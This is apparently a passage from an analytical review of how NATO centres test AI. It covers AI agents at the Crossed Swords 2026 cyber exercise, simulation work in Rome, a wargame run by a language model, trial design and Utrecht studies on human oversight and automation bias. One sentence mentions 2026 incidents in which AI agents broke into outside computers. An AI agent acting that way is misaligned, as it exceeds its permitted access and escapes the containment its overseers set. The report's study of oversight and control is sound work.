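The staff in the experiment planned first without AI and then with it, which allowed a comparison. But if they worked on the same scenario both times, they already knew it the second time and would probably have been faster even without AI. A better design would have one headquarters start with AI and another without, then have them switch conditions for a second task of similar difficulty.

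A year later, AI did more than answer questions. Crossed Swords 2026 ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. OpenAI helped, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

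The agents ran on Daybreak, the programme through which OpenAI gives vetted organisations access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Daybreak as a tool for "trusted defenders" who review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. The exercise seems to have gone further, since *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents were used in training for offensive operations combined with physical force.

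It is less clear how much freedom the agents had. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) mentions an emphasis on keeping humans in charge, and Fox and Lion reports much the same. That could mean that a person approved every command, or that someone monitored the agents and could stop them. The agents would clearly be autonomous cyber capabilities in the lawyers' sense only in the second case. It would also be useful to know how the organisers kept the agents inside the exercise network, given the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computers.

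Neither outlet gives a success or error rate. In mid-November, the front page of NATO CCDCOE still carried the notice that the exercise had begun, with no results. The participants evaluated their agents, so figures may exist, but the organisers may have good reason to keep some of them private, since a list of what the agents missed would help an attacker.

The change of supplier also affects how well anyone can compare the two years. The centre can keep an open model on its own server and run the same test again in 2028. A commercial provider updates and withdraws its models, so it may be impossible to repeat a test made with Daybreak in a later exercise. The 2026 agents were surely far more capable than the 2025 planning assistant, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the two exercises had no task in common.

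### Simulation at the Rome centre

The Rome centre combines AI and simulation in two ways. AI can work inside a simulation, where it plays the opponent, proposes courses of action or writes the scenario. Simulations can also test AI, as when a drone's software flies thousands of virtual missions before its first real one. The automated blue team at Locked Shields is an example of the second type, but it is tested on an exercise network instead of a virtual battlefield.

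The centre's yearly forum is called CA2X2, for computer-assisted analysis, exercise and experimentation. The 2025 forum took place in Rome from 23 to 25 September and covered wargaming and decision support, common standards for connecting simulations, and commercial technology. NATO M&S CoE's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) collects eight papers. In the preface, the centre's director, Colonel Felice De Rosa, says the priority is to turn insights from simulation into decisions and readiness.

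Four of the eight papers have AI or intelligent agents in their titles, and most of these concern AI inside the simulation. One is about intelligent agents in wargames. Another combines synthetic social media with AI-written scenarios and "autonomous adjudication", in which software, rather than an umpire, decides what happens after each move. CACTUS applies simulation and AI to decisions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents in cities, and the fourth paper is about automating the deployment of defence systems. The collection's disclaimer says the views are those of the individual authors, so inclusion does not make a system the centre's own or mean that NATO has approved it.

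CASTLE, by contrast, is the centre's own project. Lieutenant Colonel Piergiorgio Ventura, a physicist on its staff, describes it as a way of connecting existing tools, and AI is not its main focus. Many programs calculate how a poisonous cloud spreads, and others simulate how military units behave, but the two kinds rarely share data. A unit in a training simulation may therefore drive unaffected through the area of a cloud that exists only in another program.

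In CASTLE, one of three specialist programs first calculates the hazard: ALOHA for chemical releases, HotSpot for radiological and nuclear ones, or HPAC for either. The result goes to WISDOM, a map-based wargaming platform that the centre developed. WISDOM sends it, through a standard protocol for linking simulations, to two programs that simulate military forces, SWORD for larger formations and VBS4 for tactical training. Ventura reports several tests of whether the parts could work together. These tests do not establish whether a simulated cloud matches a real one or whether a commander decides better with the system. Still, developers who wanted to test an AI planner against a chemical attack would need something like CASTLE first.

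The hazard programs also have stated limits. HotSpot, for example, is meant for distances under 10 kilometres and periods of less than a few hours, so an analyst can tell when a simulation exceeds them. Such limits are much harder to set for an AI model of human behaviour.

In October 2026, teams from 13 countries used an AI simulation of a society to practise responding to disinformation, sabotage and other hybrid threats during SYNESIS 2026, an exercise in Latvia, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). The simulation measured public reactions and showed teams in real time whether they were keeping the public's confidence. Jānis Sārts, director of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, who described the exercise to Latvian television, said some teams were performing well.

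The teams were performing well with a simulated public. To test whether real people would react the same way, the developers could feed a past event into the model and compare its reaction with opinion polls from the time. Sārts mentioned a suitable event, the arrival of 19 drones in Poland, after which a major campaign to blame Ukraine began within four hours. If the model failed that comparison, the exercise could still give teams useful practice in working quickly together, but it could also teach them to send messages that work in the simulation and annoy real people.

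### The Joint Warfare Centre's wargame

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, is part of the alliance's command structure, not a Centre of Excellence. On 28 November 2025, it held its first wargame experiment with AI, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. A language model applied the rules, helped players, controlled one side and generated scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases.

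First the AI played a complete game by itself. Its story was coherent, but it made "critical procedural failures". In the second phase, people played with the AI's help. It was good at teaching the rules but worse at carrying them out accurately. The organisers then gave it the rules in a structured format and tried again. It followed them much better, and its rulings became clearer.

This is more candid than anything public about AI at Crossed Swords, and the failure in the first phase is worrying. Players judge a wargame partly by whether events seem plausible. If a well-written paragraph describes a tank battalion advancing 50 kilometres with no fuel, they may not notice the error and may learn a false lesson about logistics. The third phase suggests a simple remedy, since the organisers changed the format of the rules and did not need a better model. But they published no figures, so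 a "significant" improvement could mean that the AI broke half as many rules or hardly any.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to help the people who design, control and refine NATO's exercises, with the NATO-Maven Smart System as a shared digital workbench. If the AI makes a mistake while a scenario is being drafted, the designers have a chance to correct it before any player sees it.

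### What a measured trial would need

Locked Shields already has much of what a proper trial of AI requires, because 16 teams defend similar networks and receive scores. The organisers could give AI tools to eight teams chosen at random. National teams that want to win would probably object, so the rehearsal in March is a more realistic place to start.

Even then, a trial with 16 teams could reliably detect only a large effect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the AI would have to raise scores by about one and a half standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average team into the top two. If the organisers ran the same trial at both the rehearsal and the main exercise, with 32 different teams in total, they could detect an effect of about one standard deviation. A smaller benefit could still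 be well worth having, but a single year's exercise would probably be too small to detect it.

Dijk and colleagues recognise that holding only one exercise a year slows progress. They propose a test environment with automated attackers, which researchers could run many times without assembling a red team. They have also published a dataset from the 2024 rehearsal, which contains more than 400 gigabytes of network traffic and over six million log entries. The dataset includes about 13,000 internet addresses, of which 372 belonged to the red team. Because the researchers labelled the traffic as harmless or malicious, anyone can run a detection program on it and count its mistakes.

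False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. The dataset contains about a million harmless connections an hour, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would raise about 1,000 false alarms an hour. Suricata, a widely used conventional detection program, raised many alarms when nobody was attacking. The dataset is of little use for measuring how often a program blames the wrong country, because a single red team plays a single hostile state.

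Results in this field can be published. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, used several AI models to review 27 software projects. Zorz reports that the software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. The number of flaws assessed is known and the maintainers had not built the models, but the figure does not account for flaws the models missed. The centre could publish a similar measure for Crossed Swords, such as the share of an agent's proposed actions that human supervisors rejected, without revealing any technique.

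A good score in an exercise would not guarantee good performance in real use. Dijk and colleagues point out that real attacks are subtler and draw on a wider range of strategies. In an exercise, blue teams also know that an attack is coming and roughly when. A program that finds every intruder during two days of constant attack may miss one who enters quietly and waits for six months.

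## Expert judgement on AI in command and control

The centre in Utrecht has studied AI mainly by asking people who know how a headquarters works. Its staff review published research, question officers and academics at seminars, and write joint studies with universities. The air power centre in Kalkar has similarly used its own specialists to write a handbook for commanders. Most of these experts agree that people should make the decisions with advice from AI, but they disagree about whether the greater danger comes from attacks on the systems or from the people who use them.

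### How the Utrecht centre works

The Utrecht centre is the only NATO-accredited body devoted solely to command and control, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Orchestrating Transformation* (2025). Its staff contribute to NATO exercises such as Steadfast Duel and oversee the alliance's training in operations planning. They also launched a peer-reviewed journal, the *Annals of Command and Control*, with the Canadian Joint Warfare Centre.

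NATO C2COE has been interested in AI since at least 2019, when it concluded in a study that commanders want to make the final decision themselves, even where fully autonomous systems already exist. In 2020 the centre published a checklist, *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2*. A person is "in the loop" when a system needs that person's approval to act, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but the person can step in.

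The centre also gathers opinion at its annual conference. NATO C2COE reports that more than 145 people attended the 2023 event, which was on the future of NATO decision-making. The November 2025 conference in Rotterdam drew over 250 people from 29 nations. These meetings are a good way to learn what practitioners worry about, though people who choose to attend may be keener on new technology than their colleagues.

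Participants in a workshop on teams of people and machines proposed assigning each task to whichever performs it better, and testing the result in wargames. According to NATO C2COE, they also observed that machine speed is now the speed that matters. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, because a commander who insists on making every final decision will slow down a headquarters that has to keep up with a machine.

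### AI in the command cycle

In 2025 a Dutch officer, a Turkish officer and two members of the centre's staff reviewed the research and press reports on AI in command. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, organises the subject around the steps of NATO's model of the command cycle, which are sensing, processing, sensemaking, deciding, acting and assessing. Communications connect all the steps.

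Suppose an enemy column is moving towards a border. Drones and satellites detect it, and AI can filter out irrelevant images and match the rest with other reports. In the sensemaking step, AI can predict where the column is going. It can then suggest courses of action for the commander to choose from. After the commander's forces have acted, AI can help assess whether the action worked.

The claimed benefit is mostly speed. Modern sensors produce more data than a staff can read, and AI can find patterns that analysts miss. The main example is Project Maven, which the US defence department launched in 2017 to find possible targets in drone footage and other images. In 2020, according to van Rijn and colleagues, Maven identified and targeted an object in under a minute, a task that used to take 12 hours. But in 2023 the chief technology officer of US Central Command acknowledged that Maven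 did poorly at deciding the order of attacks and choosing the right weapon. AI has advanced so much since then that this assessment is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The article names ten other systems, including Ukraine's Kropyva and GIS Arta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. Van Rijn and colleagues stress that such systems belong to the sensing and processing steps and that there are no plans to hand over the deciding step. However, the systems already do part of the deciding because, according to the article, they rank targets by threat level and mission objectives.

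They also suggest that identifying targets with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy could have a significant impact in a large war. That may be true, but at that accuracy a list of 5,000 targets would contain 500 to 1,000 mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are, since hitting a school bus is far worse than hitting a decoy.

The article lists risks including inaccurate data, deception by the enemy, cyberattacks and recommendations that nobody can explain. Its most interesting discussion is about who decides what the commander sees, a problem specific to headquarters. Too much information can paralyse a commander, while heavy filtering may remove the odd detail that would have aroused suspicion. Van Rijn and colleagues want commanders to set the level of detail themselves. This is sensible, but commanders can't easily ask for information if they don't know the software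 left it out.

They conclude that the effect of AI on command is "mostly evolutionary" for now but may become revolutionary in the long run. They base this on their reading of the literature and offer no measure for judging when the change has become revolutionary.

Marcel Scherrenburg, one of the four, looks more closely at where a person must stay in the loop in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* (2025). Scherrenburg describes a missile defence system that fires by itself once every subsystem shows a green light. Such software follows fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same result. The danger is an event the rules don't cover. Scherrenburg thinks users might validate non-lethal decisions in a simulated environment, and that decisions with lethal or strategic consequences call for more ethical scrutiny.

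Scherrenburg is more optimistic about decision-support software, writing that it reduces human bias by basing decisions on data. That holds only if the data are sound. A model trained on past target lists will learn the usual mistakes of the people who compiled them.

### Ranking the risks

Rabia Saylam, another of the article's authors, also co-wrote a study that ranks the risks of AI in the command cycle. The Utrecht centre carried it out with the Turkish National Defence University and the Turkish Air Force Academy, and Springer Nature published it in the proceedings of INFUS 2025, a conference on fuzzy systems. The other authors are Mehmet Bozkurt, Serhat Saylam and Fatma Kutlu Gündoğdu.

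According to NATO C2COE's summary, "security and threats" was the biggest concern, and problems with the AI's outputs were less critical. The summary calls human oversight and the interpretation of outputs "manageable". It leaves out the number and background of the experts. It also leaves out the weight of each risk, so it is unclear how far security ranked above the others. It does not mention a sensitivity test, which would show whether the ranking changes when some of the answers change.

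The study builds on the best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015. *An extension of the best–worst method based on the spherical fuzzy sets* (Haseli, Sheikh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. An expert picks the most important ("best") and least important ("worst") risks from a list. The expert then rates, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much more important the best is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the worst.

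The weights w must add up to 1 and should match these answers as closely as possible. If the expert said that the best risk is a(j) times as important as risk j, the ratio w(best)/w(j) should be close to a(j). Similarly, w(j)/w(worst) should be close to the expert's answer comparing risk j with the worst risk. A computer chooses the weights that make the largest gap between a ratio and the matching answer as small as possible.

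To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose risk A matters twice as much as B and eight times as much as C, and B matters four times as much as C. The answers are perfectly consistent, because 2 × 4 = 8. The weights are 8/13 for A, 4/13 for B and 1/13 for C.

Real experts are rarely so consistent. If the same expert had said that B matters six times as much as C, the answers would conflict, since 2 × 6 is 12, not 8. With the best-fitting weights, the largest gap between an answer and the corresponding ratio of weights is about 0.47. A falls from 62 to 56 per cent of the total weight and B rises from 31 to 37 per cent, but the order stays the same. Dividing the gap by the largest one possible for this scale value, about 4.47, gives a consistency ratio of roughly 0.1, where zero means perfect consistency.

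The method's main advantage is that it requires few comparisons. With n risks, an expert makes 2n − 3 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For ten risks, that is 17 instead of 45, which matters when the experts are busy officers.

The Turkish and Utrecht researchers added two refinements. One is the use of spherical fuzzy sets, which Kutlu Gündoğdu helped to develop. They replace each single answer with three numbers between 0 and 1: how far the expert agrees with a statement, how far they disagree, and how much they hesitate. The squares of these numbers cannot add up to more than 1. In the scale that Haseli and colleagues use, an extreme preference is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a moderate one is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the weaker preference comes with more hesitation.

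A Z-number adds a rating of how reliable the judgement is. An expert might judge cyberattack to be "much more important" than poor translation and rate the reliability of that judgement as "fairly sure". Less reliable judgements count for less.

These refinements record an expert's doubts more faithfully, but they may not change the result. Haseli and colleagues tried a spherical version without Z-numbers on two problems, choosing a means of transport and evaluating waste management. The weights changed, but the criteria ranked in the same order as with the ordinary method. Haseli and colleagues also report consistency ratios three times better, which they take as a sign of accuracy. The ratio measures only how well an expert's answers fit together, so an expert who overrates cyberattacks in every comparison can still have a perfect one.

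How the researchers divide up the risks may matter more. In the illustration, A leads with 8/13. If the researchers had split it into two risks, each half as important, each would weigh 4/13, the same as B. "Security and threats" sounds broad enough to include stolen models, corrupted data and jammed sensors, which may explain some of its lead.

The word "manageable" also needs evidence from outside the ranking. The weights are shares of a total, so they would stay the same if every risk became twice as serious. They can show that experts worry less about human oversight than about security, but they cannot show that a headquarters has human oversight under control.

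### A handbook for commanders

In March 2026, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Kalkar published practical advice in *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026). The handbook explains without mathematics how developers collect data, train a model, test it and put it into service. Its four authors are three officers from Greece, Canada and the United States and a specialist whom the handbook lists under Airbus.

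The handbook's most useful advice is that commanders buying AI should first ask whether it suits the problem, then demand transparency from the vendor and check how the system performs on measures that matter in operations. Chochtoulas and colleagues warn that a model can fail unpredictably in conditions its training data did not cover. They recommend keeping a person in or on the loop, validating systems rigorously and making conservative assumptions where the stakes are high.

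Their central claim is that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. They add that military AI today is overwhelmingly "narrow", meaning that developers have optimised each system for one task, such as recognising images or predicting when an engine will fail. That describes many systems in service fairly well, but it is less true of the general-purpose language models that NATO has begun to use. At the latest Crossed Swords exercise, participants deployed AI agents, which can carry out decisions as well as support them.

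The claim is hardly controversial as a rule for commanders, and it matches the governability principle in NATO's AI strategy. It is harder to say whether people who receive a machine's advice still make the decision themselves.

### Does the person still decide?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) examined the question for Denmark. They interviewed seven military and industry experts from Denmark and the United States, and studied doctrine, the law and the use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer even when there are reasons to doubt it. The volume of data could also overwhelm the people meant to check the system.

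Another example with invented figures shows how this could happen. An officer who reviews 120 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. If AI raises the number to 960, the officer has 30 seconds. The rules still require a person's approval, but that approval is a much weaker check. The Centre for Military Studies (2025) in Copenhagen, which published the report, similarly concludes from Gospel and Lavender that people may end up with "a formal validation role without real critical control".

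Trabucco and Larsen still recommend that Denmark use more AI, train its officers, and give commanders enough information about a system's testing and risks to use it reasonably. Their seven interviews are enough to identify a plausible danger but not to estimate how common it is. Even so, their report weakens the case that human oversight is manageable, because the danger grows with the speed and volume that make AI attractive.

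NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a report on "meaningful human control" on 14 January 2026. Nordic Defence Sector reports that there is broad agreement that such control is necessary, but not on what it means in practice. The research group behind the report treats control as something that people, machines and organisations produce together, and that needs attention from a system's design until its retirement. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group describes 17 possible approaches, from technical design to organisational training.

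On this view, the handbook's advice to keep a person in the loop is only a start. In the example above, the headquarters could limit how many targets the system proposes, require the software to show contrary evidence, or add reviewers. All three would do more for human control than another approval button. But a commander with a small budget can't tell from a list of 17 approaches which ones work best, and finding out would take experiments.

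*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) comes closest to contradicting the Utrecht ranking. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and future scenarios. Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. An attacker can target data, algorithms or computing power, yet people remain the most vulnerable element. They fall for phishing emails, misjudge evidence under time pressure and lose skills they hand over to machines.

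The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If an enemy tricks a staff officer into revealing a password and then corrupts the data behind an AI's recommendations, one panel could correctly classify the incident as a security problem and another as human error. The classification matters for spending, because the first suggests better network defences and the second suggests training.

Kunertova also points out that people may struggle to tell an attack on a complex AI system from an ordinary malfunction. A commander whose map stops showing enemy forces in a valley would have to decide whether the enemy had left, the software had failed or an opponent had interfered with it. Kunertova therefore wants NATO to maintain and rehearse backup systems for passing on information, so that a headquarters can keep working while it investigates.

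She also recommends that NATO delegate authority in advance for situations in which time is very short. This would move the human decision earlier, on the assumption that a person will sometimes be unable to approve each action. Like the lawyers' idea of control in advance, it depends on foresight.

### From opinions to tests

Structured expert opinion is useful for setting priorities. If officers from several countries independently rank corrupted data among their top concerns, a centre with limited staff should probably test for it early. Expert opinion can also reveal shared worries about problems that have not yet caused an accident, and collecting it costs much less than running an exercise.

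The four publications from Utrecht have overlapping authors, so they are not four independent confirmations. Scherrenburg wrote the paper on human oversight, led the 2019 study and co-wrote the 2025 article, while Rabia Saylam worked on both the article and the risk ranking. A second panel from other countries, working from a list that divides the risks differently, would be a better check on the ranking than more elaborate mathematics.

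Even a large panel of experts cannot establish how often a system fails or whether commanders decide better with it. Over-reliance is quite easy to measure directly. Researchers could give staff officers a planning problem with AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. A second group would solve the same problem from the raw reports alone. If the officers with AI were faster but missed errors that the others caught, the centre would know roughly how much accuracy they had given up for the extra speed.
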